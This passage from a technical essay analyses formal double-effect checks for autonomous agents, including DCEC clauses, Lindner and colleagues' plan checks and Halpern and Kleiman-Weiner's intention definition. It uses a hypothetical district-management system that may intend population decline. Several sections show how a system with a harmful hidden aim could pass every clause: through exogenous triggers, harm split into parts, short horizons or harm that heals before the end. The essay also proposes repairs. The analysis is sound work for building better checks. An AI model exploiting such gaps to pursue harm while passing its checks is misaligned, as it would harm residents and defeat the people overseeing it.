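F3b therefore gives an additional reason against the sixth cut but doesn't change the verdict. It would if the harm of −4 built up evenly, at −0.2 a year. A system that intends the decline from its first year would then fail F3b with any horizon from year 7 onwards. It wouldn't fail F2 until year 9, when the running total drops below the threshold, after 0.8 in year 7 and 0.6 in year 8. With a horizon of year 7 or 8, the check would stop a system that intends the decline but allow the same cut by a system that doesn't.

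### When a hard winter starts the decline

In the delayed version, suppose that the hard winter comes in year 12 and the population reaches 5,000 in year 32. In the event calculus, the programmer would write an axiom under which the winter starts $d$ if at least six services are closed at the time. The event that starts the decline is the winter and not a cut. For a system that wants the decline, three statements are then true of every cut:

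$$\Gamma\vdash\mathbf{I}(a,t,Holds(d,32)),\qquad \mu(d,32)<0,\qquad d\notin\alpha_I^{a,t}$$

The system intends the decline, and the decline is bad, but F3b doesn't apply to it because the cut doesn't start it. F2 also leaves out the decline, since it adds up only the effects that the action starts or ends. Each cut therefore scores 1 and passes, even if the decline counts as −20 and the whole programme has a net value of −10. If the system wants the decline for its own sake and no good comes of it, all ten cuts also pass F4 and so satisfy every clause.

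DCEC can even prove in advance that the decline will happen. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, a follow-up to their first paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) state a rule, R13, under which an agent later perceives whatever it intends. In DCEC, perception implies knowledge and knowledge implies truth, so whatever an agent intends comes about. They acknowledge that the rule ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions. In the district's case, a single axiom recording the intended decline is enough to prove the decline, and the cuts still pass F3b.

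The follow-up also supplies the missing formula for F5, the condition on reluctance. The agent must want to be in a situation with a permitted action that has no bad effects, and must believe that it would not do there what it is about to do. The condition applies only if the action has bad effects, which the follow-up again defines as bad fluents that the action starts or good ones that it ends. No cut in the delayed version has such effects, so F5 does not require the system to be reluctant and cannot expose one that is eager for the decline.

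### A broader sense of "starts"

One could object that this reading of "starts" is too narrow. Throwing the switch in the trolley case only sends the trolley onto the side track, and the man there dies later, when the trolley reaches him. If his death isn't an effect of throwing the switch, there is nothing to weigh in the check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each scenario with and without the action and used the results for F2, so they may count an effect as the action's own if it occurs only in the simulation with the action.

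This broader reading gives a different result for the winter. Suppose the axioms include only the cuts made so far. When the winter comes, six services are closed if the sixth cut has been made, and five if it hasn't. Decline follows only in the first case, so the sixth cut counts as starting $d$ and fails, as it does in the threshold version.

But if the axioms include all ten cuts, removing any one still leaves nine services closed when the winter comes, and the decline happens anyway. No single cut makes a difference, so all ten pass again. R13 creates this situation, because if the axioms record in year 1 that the system intends all ten cuts, R13 lets them prove that all ten will happen. The broader reading can therefore stop a system that decides on the cuts one at a time, but not one that settled on the whole programme at the start.

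### When the decline comes in ten parts

In the gradual version, every cut has a bad effect of its own. Cut $k$ starts the fluent $d_k$, "the district is losing 25 people a year because of cut $k$". For the cut to fail F3b, the axioms must prove that the system intends $d_k$, and an axiom that the system intends the population to halve is not enough to prove this.

DCEC has rules that extend an agent's knowledge and beliefs to everything that follows from them, but no such rule for intentions. Adding one would destroy the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, because a bystander who intends to turn the trolley and knows that this will kill a man would then intend his death. Without such a rule, even if the system knows that the ten losses add up to half the population, it doesn't follow that the system intends any of them.

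A programmer could add a narrower rule, under which an agent that intends an end also intends its chosen means to that end. Each loss of 500 people is a means to halving the population, so a system that intends the halving would fail F3b on every cut. The rule would not change the result in the delayed version, where the means to the decline are the closed services. The system would intend those closures, but a closed service has no negative value in the model, and F3b forbids only intended bad effects.

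The verdict can also depend on how the programmer writes the intention down. The axioms might record a single intention that $d_1$ through $d_{10}$ all hold. If this intention were split into its ten parts, every cut would fail F3b. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't list a rule for splitting intentions, but their trolley simulation seems to need one, because the agent derives a single intention that neither $P_1$ nor $P_2$ ever dies, while F3a requires an intention about a single fluent. If the prover may split the intention to save two people, it should also be able to split an intention to lose ten groups of residents.

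### Splitting the harm doesn't fool F2 by itself

It might seem that a large harm could slip past F2 in small pieces. It can't, as long as the pieces add up. Let $s_k$ be the saving from cut $k$ and $h_k$ the size of its harm. If each of $n$ cuts passes, so that $s_k-h_k>\gamma$ for every $k$, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(s_k-h_k)>n\gamma\geq\gamma$$

and the whole programme passes too. If the whole decline counts as −4, each cut has a net value of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and passes, and the programme passes with 6. If it counts as −20, each cut has a net value of 1 − 2 = −1 and fails.

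Splitting the programme into separate cuts makes F2 stricter, because each cut has to meet the same fixed threshold. With a total harm of −7, each cut is worth 0.3 and fails, although the whole programme is worth 3.

The argument depends on the horizon including all of the harm. A harm of −2 spread over twenty years comes to −0.1 a year. If the check covers only the first four years, each cut has a net value of 0.6, and the system can make all ten cuts at an eventual net loss of 10. Over five years, the net value of each cut is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so every cut fails.

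The argument also requires that the harms of the separate cuts add up to at least the harm of the whole. They don't when the cuts do damage only in combination. In the delayed version, each cut alone has a harm of 0, but the ten together have a harm of 4 or 20.

### Decline as a means

F4, as printed, isn't limited to harms that the action starts, so it can apply to a decline that starts with a hard winter. Suppose the district's deficit is too large for ten savings to cover, and the budget balances in year 33 only because there are 5,000 fewer people to look after. Suppose also that the balanced budget has a tiny positive value, so that it counts as a good effect without changing the sums, and that the programmer names the population and the budget separately. The test for a means then drops every axiom that mentions the population. Without those axioms, the budget never balances, so the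 decline is a means to the balanced budget and the cut fails F4.

For this to work, the horizon has to include year 33, and the axioms have to prove that the decline will happen. From the sixth cut onwards, the closures already made and the winter are together enough to prove it. For the first five cuts, the axioms must also include the later cuts, or else record the intended decline and use R13.

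F4 can't stop a system that wants the decline as an end if nothing good depends on the decline. It also lets through a system that relies on the decline unnecessarily. If the savings alone would balance the budget, the budget still balances without the axioms about the population, so the decline doesn't count as a means. F4 can also wrongly reject cuts, because it doesn't mention intentions. If the budget does depend on the decline, the cuts fail even for a system that regrets losing any residents.

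The wide scope of F4 causes a further problem. Suppose that the same system mends a street lamp in year 3. The decline and the balanced budget still lie ahead, and the decline is still a means to the balanced budget, so mending the lamp fails F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal condition is about the bad effects of the action, and they presumably didn't mean to forbid such repairs. But if F4 covered only the bad fluents that an action starts, it would miss the decline after the winter, just as F3b does.

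A system can therefore intend the decline, bring it about and pass every clause on all ten cuts under these conditions:

1. The axioms prove that no cut is prohibited.
2. The system also intends the saving from each cut.
3. Within the horizon, the effects that each cut starts or ends have a net value above $\gamma$.
4. No cut starts a bad fluent that the axioms prove the system intends.
5. Within the horizon, the axioms don't make any good effect depend on the decline.

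### Repairing the check

The simplest repair is a longer horizon, which works if the harm comes from a particular cut or if a later good depends on the decline. In the delayed version, it doesn't help against a system that intends the decline as an end, because even with an infinite horizon, F3b covers only what the cut starts.

Their other suggestion is to require that all of an agent's actions comply. As printed, the formula covers every type of action at every moment, including actions that the agent never takes. An agent that could push someone off a bridge would fail even if it never did. A more sensible version covers only actions that happen:

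$$\forall\alpha,t.\ happens(action(a,\alpha),t)\rightarrow\mathcal{DDE}(\Gamma,\sigma,a,\alpha,t,H)$$

If each of the ten cuts passes by itself, the system still complies. Checking other situations too, such as milder winters, would only add more tests of single cuts.

A third repair is to ban every intended bad effect, whatever its source. For every fluent $f$ and every moment $y$ after the action and up to the horizon, if $\mu(f,y)<0$, then

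$$\Gamma\not\vdash\mathbf{I}(a,t,Holds(f,y))$$

This closes the gap for any intention that the axioms record. A system that intends the decline fails on its first cut, whether the decline starts with the sixth cut, with a winter or in ten small parts.

Unfortunately, the new clause then forbids everything else the system does too. If the system sends an ambulance in year 3 or reopens a library while still intending the decline, it violates the clause. The original check forbids Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's dog-killing car to hit a dog, and the new clause would also forbid it to brake at a red light. The clause now tests whether the agent has any bad intentions, so it gives the same answer for every action. That goes beyond the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as being about harm that someone brings about, because sending an ambulance doesn't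 bring about the decline.

The ban would be more reasonable if it covered only intended harms that the action helps to cause. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* has a rule that could help identify these harms. Under this rule, "if $\phi$ were true, $\psi$ would be true" is provable if some subset of the axioms is consistent with $\phi$ and, together with $\phi$, proves $\psi$. A programmer could then count a cut as helping to cause the decline if there would have been no decline without it.

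The prover may choose the subset of axioms freely, which is a problem because it can discard the other nine cuts as well when showing that one cut matters. The event calculus assumes that nothing happens unless the axioms entail it, so the prover can then prove that the services stay open and the population holds steady. In the same way, it can prove that there would have been no decline if the system hadn't mended the street lamp. The search is also slow because in the worst case it covers every subset of the axioms. Forty axioms, about as many as in the trolley simulations, have roughly a trillion subsets. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's tests of the rule on 16 problems with 2 to 15 premises each, proving a true counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average.

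A better criterion for the delayed version would say that a cut helps to cause the decline if it belongs to a group of closures that is large enough for the winter to start the decline but would be too small without that cut. Each of the ten cuts belongs to such a group of six, while the ambulance and the street lamp belong to none. But to apply this criterion to a cut in year 1, the checker needs information about closures planned for later years, so it can no longer assess the cut by itself.

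The table gives the verdicts for a horizon of year 40, with all ten cuts in the axioms and "starts" in the narrow sense. The axioms record the intended decline wherever it is a means or an end. The balanced budget depends on the decline only in rows where the decline is a means, and no other good depends on the decline.

| What starts the decline | Role of the decline | Clauses as printed | With a ban on every intended harm |
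|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth cut | Side effect | Sixth cut fails F2 | Sixth cut fails F2 |
| The sixth cut | Means | All ten cuts fail F4; the sixth also fails F2 and F3b | All ten cuts fail |
| The sixth cut | End | Sixth cut fails F2 and F3b | All ten cuts fail |
| A hard winter | Side effect | All ten cuts pass | All ten cuts pass |
| A hard winter | Means | All ten cuts fail F4 | All ten cuts fail |
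| A hard winter | End | All ten cuts pass | All ten cuts fail |
| Each cut, in part | Side effect | All pass if the harm is −4; all fail F2 if it is −20 | All pass if the harm is −4; all fail F2 if it is −20 |
| Each cut, in part | Means | All ten cuts fail F4, and also F2 if the harm is −20 | All ten cuts fail |
| Each cut, in part | End | All pass if the harm is −4; all fail F2 if it is −20 | All ten cuts fail |

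## Checking the whole plan

The most promising repair to the act-level check needed information about cuts planned for later years. A plan-level check already has this information, because its input is the whole sequence of actions. One reason for judging whole plans is that early losses can lead to later gains. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues give a second reason: several actions together can cause something that none of them causes alone, so testing them one by one may find no cause.

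The definitions below come from this paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. Lindner also lists a journal version from 2020, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*.

### The planning model

Lindner and colleagues write a planning task as $\Pi=\langle V,A,s_0,s_\star\rangle$, for its variables, actions, starting state and goal. A fact is a variable with a value, such as $lever=left$. An effect can have its own condition. For example, the tram's advance in the switch case has the effect

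$$tram=left\ \rhd\ man:=dead$$

which means that the man dies if the tram is on the left track at that moment. (In the DCEC paper, the same triangle meant "is a means to".)

At each step, the agent's action takes effect before any exogenous event scheduled for that time. If the plan ends before the last scheduled event, the model adds empty actions until that event has happened. The horizon is therefore the end of the plan or the last scheduled event, whichever comes later. In the district case, the last cut comes in year 10, but an event listed for year 33 would extend the check until then.

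A utility function $u$ gives a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. The value of an action doesn't depend on its effects, so a programmer can mark pushing people off bridges as bad in itself. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts:

$$u(s)=\sum_{v=d\ \text{holds in}\ s}u(v=d)$$

The check uses this sum only for the final state.

Because the goal serves as the agent's intention, the checker can find bad intentions by checking the facts in $s_\star$, without a prover. The result depends on the quality of the written goal.

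The model also has to determine what would have happened without some action or effect. Removing one step often makes a later step impossible, and a strict planner would then reject the whole plan. Lindner and colleagues instead skip any action whose precondition no longer holds and continue with the rest.

### Harm, means and double effect

Definition 3 in the paper gives a do-no-harm principle, under which a plan is impermissible if the agent could have avoided a harm by doing less. Let $X$ be a set of actions in the plan $\pi$, and let $\pi_{-X}$ be the plan with those actions replaced by empty ones. Any harmful fact that holds at the end of $\pi$ must also hold at the end of $\pi_{-X}$ for every $X$. The principle always permits doing nothing, but it forbids pulling the lever in the switch case, because the one man survives if nobody pulls it.

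Definition 5 says what a means is. This time the actions stay in the plan and only one of their effects disappears. A fact $m$ is a means to a goal fact $e$ if $e$ holds at the end of the plan and

$$\exists X\subseteq\pi:\ \text{after deleting } m \text{ from the effects of the actions in } X,\ e \text{ no longer holds at the end}$$

In the footbridge case, if we delete the effect "dead on track" from the push, the man stays on the bridge and the tram kills the five. His death is therefore a means to saving them.

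The definition considers every set of actions because testing one action at a time can miss a means. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object in the room becomes visible. The lit room is clearly a means to seeing the object. But if we delete "the room is lit" from the lamp's effects, the candle still lights the room, and if we delete it from the candle's effects, the lamp still does. The object stays in the dark only if we delete the effect from both actions.

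Deleting the effect everywhere isn't enough either. Suppose a plan involves pressing a toggle switch twice, so the light ends up as it began. Deleting both presses leaves the light in the same state, but deleting only one changes it. To catch both examples, the test has to check every combination of deletions.

The tea example in Lindner and colleagues' 2018 workshop paper shows why they wanted a counterfactual definition. Under the DCEC planner sketch, Bob's desire for tea would count as a means to serving Alice.

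Definition 7 then combines these ideas into double effect. A plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan has negative utility.
2. At least one goal fact has positive utility.
3. No goal fact has negative utility.
4. No harmful fact in the final state is a means to a goal fact.
5. The final state has positive total utility.

Pulling the lever passes all five conditions. Pushing the man fails conditions 1 and 4. It fails condition 1 because the model gives the push a utility of −1. It passes condition 5 with a final utility of 4, the same as pulling the lever.

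Condition 5 adds up the utility of everything in the final state, including facts that the plan doesn't affect. If the model of a district also lists a good hospital worth 50, a plan that does 40 units of damage and no good can still pass. A flood worth −50 on the other side of the district would make a harmless plan fail. A simple repair is to subtract the utility of the state that the empty plan would have reached. The numbers below leave out these background facts.

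### The ten cuts as one plan

To write the district case as a planning task, let $n$ be the number of closed services. Each cut raises $n$ by 1, and the fact $n=k$ has utility $k$, so ten cuts have a utility of 10. The fact $decline=yes$ has a utility of −4 or −20. A balanced budget again has a tiny positive utility. For a system that relies on the savings, an event in year 33 balances the budget if $n=10$. For one that relies on the decline, the event does so if $decline=yes$.

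In the threshold version, each cut also has the effect

$$n=5\ \rhd\ decline:=yes$$

so whichever cut comes sixth starts the decline. In the delayed version, this effect belongs to the hard winter instead, and its condition is that at least six services are closed. In the gradual version, each cut $k$ produces its own harmful fact, $d_k$.

Suppose that we skip one cut in the threshold or delayed version. Nine cuts remain, and the district still declines. The same is true for each of the ten cuts, so a test that skips one action at a time can't attribute the decline to any of them. Definition 3 considers all 1,024 ways of keeping or skipping the ten cuts. The decline doesn't happen if five or fewer remain, and the number of such sub-plans is

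$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{10}{i}=1+10+45+120+210+252=638$$

One of them would be enough to show that the plan causes the decline. The test attributes the harm to the whole plan without identifying which cut caused it.

The programme therefore violates the do-no-harm principle even if the decline is a side effect. Double effect can permit it, depending on how bad the decline is. If the decline counts as −4, the final state is worth 6 and the plan passes. If it counts as −20, the final state is worth −10 and the plan fails condition 5. Unlike the act-level verdicts, these verdicts on the whole plan don't depend on whether the decline starts with the sixth cut, starts with a winter or happens in ten parts.

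But condition 5 doesn't compare the plan with better ones. If the harm were −9, the ten cuts would pass with a final utility of 1, even though stopping after five would give a utility of 5 and nobody would leave. The stricter versions of the doctrine, under which an agent should avoid harm that isn't needed for the good, would rule out the ten cuts.

If the decline is one of the system's ends, $decline=yes$ is one of its goal facts, and the plan fails condition 3. This holds whether a cut or a winter starts the decline, which closes the gap in F3b. A plan with all ten parts of a gradual decline as goals also fails, because the checker tests each goal fact separately.

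A programmer might instead record "the population has halved" as an eleventh fact with utility 0, to avoid counting the same harm twice. A system whose goal is to halve the population would then pass condition 3, but it would still fail condition 4 because each of the ten losses is a means to the halving.

If the system needs the decline to balance the budget, condition 4 applies. In the threshold version, deleting the decline from the sixth cut leaves all ten services closed but the budget unbalanced, so the decline is a means. It would also be a means if each of the last five cuts could start the decline alone, but the checker would then have to delete the effect from all five at once, as with the candle and the lamp. Of the 1,024 possible deletions, 32 would do this.

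| Role of the decline | Started by the sixth cut | Started by a hard winter | Produced in ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Means | Fails 4 | Passes under the 2019 wording | Fails 4 |
| End | Fails 3 and 4 | Fails 3 | Fails 3 and 4 |

The table uses a harm of −4. With a harm of −20, every plan in it also fails condition 5. The intended declines in the last row also fail condition 4 wherever the cuts produce them, because a fact can count as a means to itself under Definition 5.

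### When the world produces the means

One cell in the table looks wrong. A system passes if it relies on a decline after a hard winter but fails if it relies on a decline after its own sixth cut.

The decline never counts as a means because Definition 5 deletes effects only from actions in $\pi$, which Lindner and colleagues define as a sequence of the agent's own actions. The winter is an exogenous event, so its effects stay in place. No cut has the effect $decline:=yes$, so there is no decline effect to delete, and the budget balances in every test.

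Lindner and colleagues may not have intended this. Their workshop paper first gives a preliminary definition that covers effects of "an endogenous or exogenous action", where endogenous means the agent's own. The formal definition that follows again mentions only actions in $\pi$. Their switch case doesn't show which reading they intended. The man is killed by the tram's advance, which is exogenous, but his death isn't a means on either reading, because the five would survive without it.

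The two readings would give different verdicts on Thomson's loop case, in which the tram hits the one workman and his body keeps it from reaching the five. The narrow reading permits pulling the lever, because that is the agent's only action and it doesn't itself kill anyone. On the other reading, the checker may also delete the death from the effects of the tram's advance. The tram then carries on and kills the five, so the death counts as a means and the plan fails the test. Thomson thought the bystander may turn the tram, but she probably wouldn't have accepted the narrow reading's explanation.

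Extending the deletion to exogenous events would catch the system that relies on the winter, but it would also catch a surgeon who transplants a kidney from someone who died in an accident. The patient's recovery depends on the donor's death, even though the surgeon had no part in that death.

A better repair combines Definitions 3 and 5. A harm would violate condition 4 only if it is a means and some sub-plan avoids it. The test for whether it is a means would include exogenous effects. The donor dies whatever the surgeon does, so the transplant passes. The decline is necessary for the budget, and 638 sub-plans avoid it, so the ten cuts fail.

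Lindner and colleagues construct a plan with a single action that produces a harm and another effect. Given the other effect, the goal can't be reached without the harm, so the harm is a means. But if the agent skips the action, an exogenous event produces both the harm and the goal anyway. Definition 6, their rule against using harm as a means, forbids this plan, while the do-no-harm principle allows it. The combined rule would allow it too.

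### How hard the check is

The number of combinations doubles with each additional action, and Lindner and colleagues show that this growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. They also analyse a principle named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a plan if its final state contains a harm that another plan could have prevented.

| Principle | What the checker has to consider | Complexity |
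|---|---|---|
| Deontological (condition 1 alone) | Each action's own utility | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Every sub-plan | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | Every way of deleting a harmful effect | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same deletions, plus four easy conditions | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Every state the agent could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete |

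A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, and nobody knows a method that always solves them in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as those in co-NP.

Deciding whether a plan satisfies double effect is in co-NP. If a plan fails condition 4, a short proof of this consists of a harmful fact and a set of actions from which to delete it. The checker makes those deletions and reruns the plan once to confirm that a goal fact is missing. It can check the other four conditions directly.

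To show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, Lindner and colleagues start from 3SAT. This is the problem of choosing true or false for a number of variables so that every clause in a list comes out true, where each clause offers three alternatives. They work out the construction for the do-no-harm principle and only outline the change needed for means. One way to fill in the outline is this:

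1. The plan has one action for each variable, and all these actions produce the same harmful fact.
2. After each action, an exogenous event sets the corresponding variable to true if the harm is present, and then removes the harm. Deleting the harm from an action therefore makes its variable false.
3. A final action produces the harm once more.
4. The goal already holds at the start. A last event cancels it only if the final harm is missing and the chosen values make every clause true.

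The harm is then a means to the goal exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. With a utility of 2 for the goal and −1 for the harm, the plan meets the other four conditions, so the verdict depends only on condition 4. Any fast method for checking double effect could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

The printed proof for the do-no-harm principle contains a slip. Two of its actions set a variable $b$ to the harmful value it already has at the start, so no sub-plan could avoid the harm. The proof works if the first of these actions sets $b$ to the harmless value instead.

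These are worst-case results. If the district system made one cut a month for ten years, its plan would have 120 steps and about $10^{36}$ sub-plans. But if the cuts were interchangeable, only their number would matter, and the checker would need to try only 121 cases. Cuts to real services aren't interchangeable, and a checker would need information about how they interact before it could use such a shortcut.

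### Finding permissible plans

A checker can only accept or reject a plan that already exists. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, looked for permissible plans directly. He used the do-no-harm principle, not double effect, and modified A\*, a standard search method that explores the most promising partial plans first. A\* ranks them by their cost so far, $g$, plus an estimate of the remaining cost, $h$. Benninger added a penalty for harm:

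$$f=g+\omega\,g_{moral}+h$$

In the full version, the penalty $g_{moral}$ is the largest number of harms in the current state that any one sub-plan would have avoided. An approximate version counts every harm, whoever caused it. A third version has no penalty and tests only finished plans. All three test a finished plan against every sub-plan before accepting it.

The test problems came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto goal squares. Benninger added a cat, which the player can kill by stepping or pushing a crate onto its square, and a railway line on which a crate causes a train crash. These are his results with a common planning heuristic and a limit of one hour:

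| Problem | Plan cost, ignoring harm | Plan cost, permissible | Time, ignoring harm | Time, full penalty | Time, approximate penalty | Time, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 s | 0.429 s | 0.011 s | 0.010 s |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 s | 0.767 s | 0.039 s | 0.040 s |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | over 1 hour | 0.213 s | 0.629 s |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | over 1 hour | 775 s | 809 s |

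Problem 4 adds an unpreventable train crash to problem 3 at the first time step. Under the do-no-harm principle, the player isn't to blame for this crash, but the program has to verify that no sub-plan avoids it. A plan with 22 actions has 4,194,304 sub-plans. In problem 3, the permissible plan ends without any harm, so the program has nothing to test. The amount of checking therefore depends heavily on how much harm occurs, including harm that isn't the agent's fault.

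Testing only finished plans worked surprisingly well, even though the program rejected 5,618 of them in problem 4. Most took almost no time to reject, because Benninger's program first compares each plan with doing nothing, which already avoids most of the harm. He suggests that adding a penalty during the search might compare better with this method under principles that don't always permit doing nothing.

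The experiments also showed a weakness in skipping impossible actions. In the original Sokoban model, each move specifies its starting square. If the checker skips the first move, the player is in the wrong place for the second, and the checker may skip the remaining moves too. It can then miss a sub-plan that would have prevented a crash. Using moves without fixed squares solved this, but the time needed to translate one small problem for the planner rose from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

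Preconditions also matter in the district. Suppose each cut requires the previous one, for instance because the same team must move from one closed service to the next. Skipping the first cut then cancels all ten. Skipping any one of the first six prevents the decline, so the decline disappears in 1,008 of the 1,024 sub-plans.

People who have to approve a plan may want to know what would have to change. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets a user suggest an alternative. The system adds the suggestion to the planning task as a constraint, finds a new plan and compares the verdicts on the two plans. In the paper's example, a care robot lies to an old man to make him exercise, and the user asks for a plan in which it begs him instead. The system outputs the explanation that the first plan is impermissible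 because lying is bad, while the second is permissible because begging isn't. Krarup and colleagues had not yet tested whether such explanations help users. A district councillor could use the same method to ask for a plan that stops after five cuts.

Somebody also has to supply the moral rules. The HERA library now has a tutorial on writing moral planning tasks, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a language model turns broad principles such as beneficence and privacy into specific rules for a planner. A human expert reviews and ranks the rules before the planner uses them. This saves work, but if the expert didn't notice that a rule about slow population loss was missing, the planner would still not account for that loss.

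### Harm that heals before the end

Because only the final state counts, a plan that causes serious harm can pass if the harm is gone at the end. Suppose a new housing estate brings the district's population back to 10,000 in year 36, and the model then sets $decline$ to $no$. The ten cuts now have a final utility of 10, even if the decline would have counted as −20. Condition 4 doesn't apply either, since it covers only harmful facts in the final state. The plan would pass even if the system needed the decline to balance its budget in year 33.

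Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their do-no-harm principle allows harm that heals later. They suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true. In the district, the fact "there has been a decline" would have negative utility and remain in the final state. The programmer has to foresee which harms need such a fact, and a single fact can't distinguish a one-year decline from a thirty-year one.

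A more general answer is to evaluate the whole history, meaning every state and action from start to finish. In the model of Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2023, values are formulas of linear temporal logic. This logic has operators for time, including $\mathsf{G}$ for "from now on" and $\mathsf{F}$ for "at some point". Two values for the district might be

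$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg decline\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg decline$$

The first value requires that the district never declines. The second requires only that it isn't in decline at the end, because in a finite history "at some point, from then on" is equivalent to "at the last moment". The housing estate secures the second value but not the first.

Grandi and colleagues rank values by importance and compare plans at the highest rank first. In their example, a childcare robot has one toy and two children. The most important values are that each child has a toy, and a lesser one is that both have the same number of toys. The robot gives the toy to one child, but it would keep the toy if equality were the most important value. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), by the same three researchers and Rachid Alami, had already compared plans for a single agent. Comparing two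 complete plans takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

A strict ranking fits poorly with the doctrine's requirement of proportion. If "never decline" ranks above the savings, no amount of money can justify even a short decline, whether the harm is 4 or 20. If it ranks below them, any saving can justify any decline. And after one year of decline, the value $\mathsf{G}\,\neg decline$ is already broken, so another twenty-nine years don't make the plan any worse.

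The 2023 model also defines two kinds of blame for plans that involve several agents. An agent is passively blameworthy for violating a value if, given what the others do, it could have avoided the violation by acting differently. It is actively blameworthy if its plan makes it impossible for the others to prevent the violation. If the council could reopen services in time to stop the decline, the district system would be passively but not actively blameworthy for a plan with ten cuts. Both tests have a horizon and are PSPACE-complete.

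*Formal Raising* (2026) also applies ethical requirements to a system's behaviour over time, and not just to single states. It proposes to verify them throughout the system's development instead of only when the system chooses a plan.

None of the values in the childcare example refers to the robot's aims, and the logic of Grandi and colleagues has no operator for intention. Its formulas can describe a decline and the actions before it, but not whether the decline was an end, a means or a side effect. The three systems in the district case make the same ten cuts and produce the same history, so they get the same verdict.

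## Inferring intention from an agent's policy

A double-effect check requires the agent's intentions as input, and the checks so far take them from a separate record, such as an axiom in DCEC, a planner's goal or HERA's hand-written lists. Many learned agents have no such record, because training gives them a policy but no plan or goal that a checker could look up.

By one definition, such an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain anyway. The bystander at the switch would still turn the trolley if the one workman were sure to die that day, so he doesn't intend that death. The bystander on the footbridge would have no reason to push the fat man if the man were about to fall onto the track by himself, so the bystander intends him to land there.

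### Outcomes that are certain anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns this idea into a definition. It describes the world with variables and equations, as HERA does, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Unlike in DCEC, the utilities are the agent's own, so a death can have positive utility for an agent that wants it.

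They show that testing one outcome at a time isn't enough. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. If he wants only Rufus dead, the simple test works, because he wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but he would if Sibella were. Now suppose he wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus were certain to die, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple test then implies that he intends neither death.

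Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables. Let $REF(a)$ be a set of alternatives to action $a$, which they call the reference set. An agent intends to affect a variable by doing $a$ if the variable belongs to some set $O$ for which

$$EU(a)\ \le\ \max_{a'\in REF(a)} EU(a'\mid O \text{ as under } a)$$

and no smaller part of $O$ satisfies the same inequality. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative, supposing that everything in $O$ turned out as it would have under $a$. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent has no further reason to do $a$. For Louis, $O$ contains both deaths, so he intends each of them. The rule about smaller parts keeps out Sibella's death when he wants only Rufus dead.

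An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, under which the agent intends only the best value that it thinks the variable could take.

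### Ten losses as one set

The gradual version of the district case has the same structure as the bomb case, with ten losses in place of two deaths. Suppose the system assigns a value of 2 to each loss of 500 people, 0 to the savings and −0.5 to running the programme. The only alternative is to make no cuts.

Making all ten cuts is worth 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 to this system. If one loss were certain anyway, making no cuts would be worth 2, so the system would still go ahead. Even if nine losses were certain, making no cuts would be worth only 18. Making no cuts is the better choice only if all ten losses are certain, because it is then worth 20.

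If each loss were tested separately, none would therefore count as intended, although the system intends the ten together. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends each loss because each belongs to the smallest set that changes its choice. DCEC had no rule for deriving an intention about any of the ten parts from an intention to halve the population. Their definition provides one, and under it every cut would fail F3b.

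A system that values each saving at 1 and each loss at 0 gets a different result. Making no cuts is worth 0 to it however many losses are certain, so it doesn't intend any of the losses.

The definition has an odd consequence if the programme costs the first system 3 instead of 0.5. All ten cuts are then worth 17 after that cost, and nine certain losses, worth 18, are enough to change the system's choice. Each loss belongs to some set of nine, so the system intends each loss but not all ten together. This hardly matters for double effect, since one intended harm is enough to forbid the plan.

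In the delayed version, the decline is a single variable worth 20 to the system. If the decline were certain anyway, the system would make no cuts, so it intends the decline even though a hard winter starts it. This inference works only if we compare the whole programme with making no cuts. If we compare making one cut with skipping it while the other nine go ahead, the decline happens either way and can't be a reason for that cut. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that the definition applies to an agent's strategy as well as to a single action, and the district case needs the strategy version.

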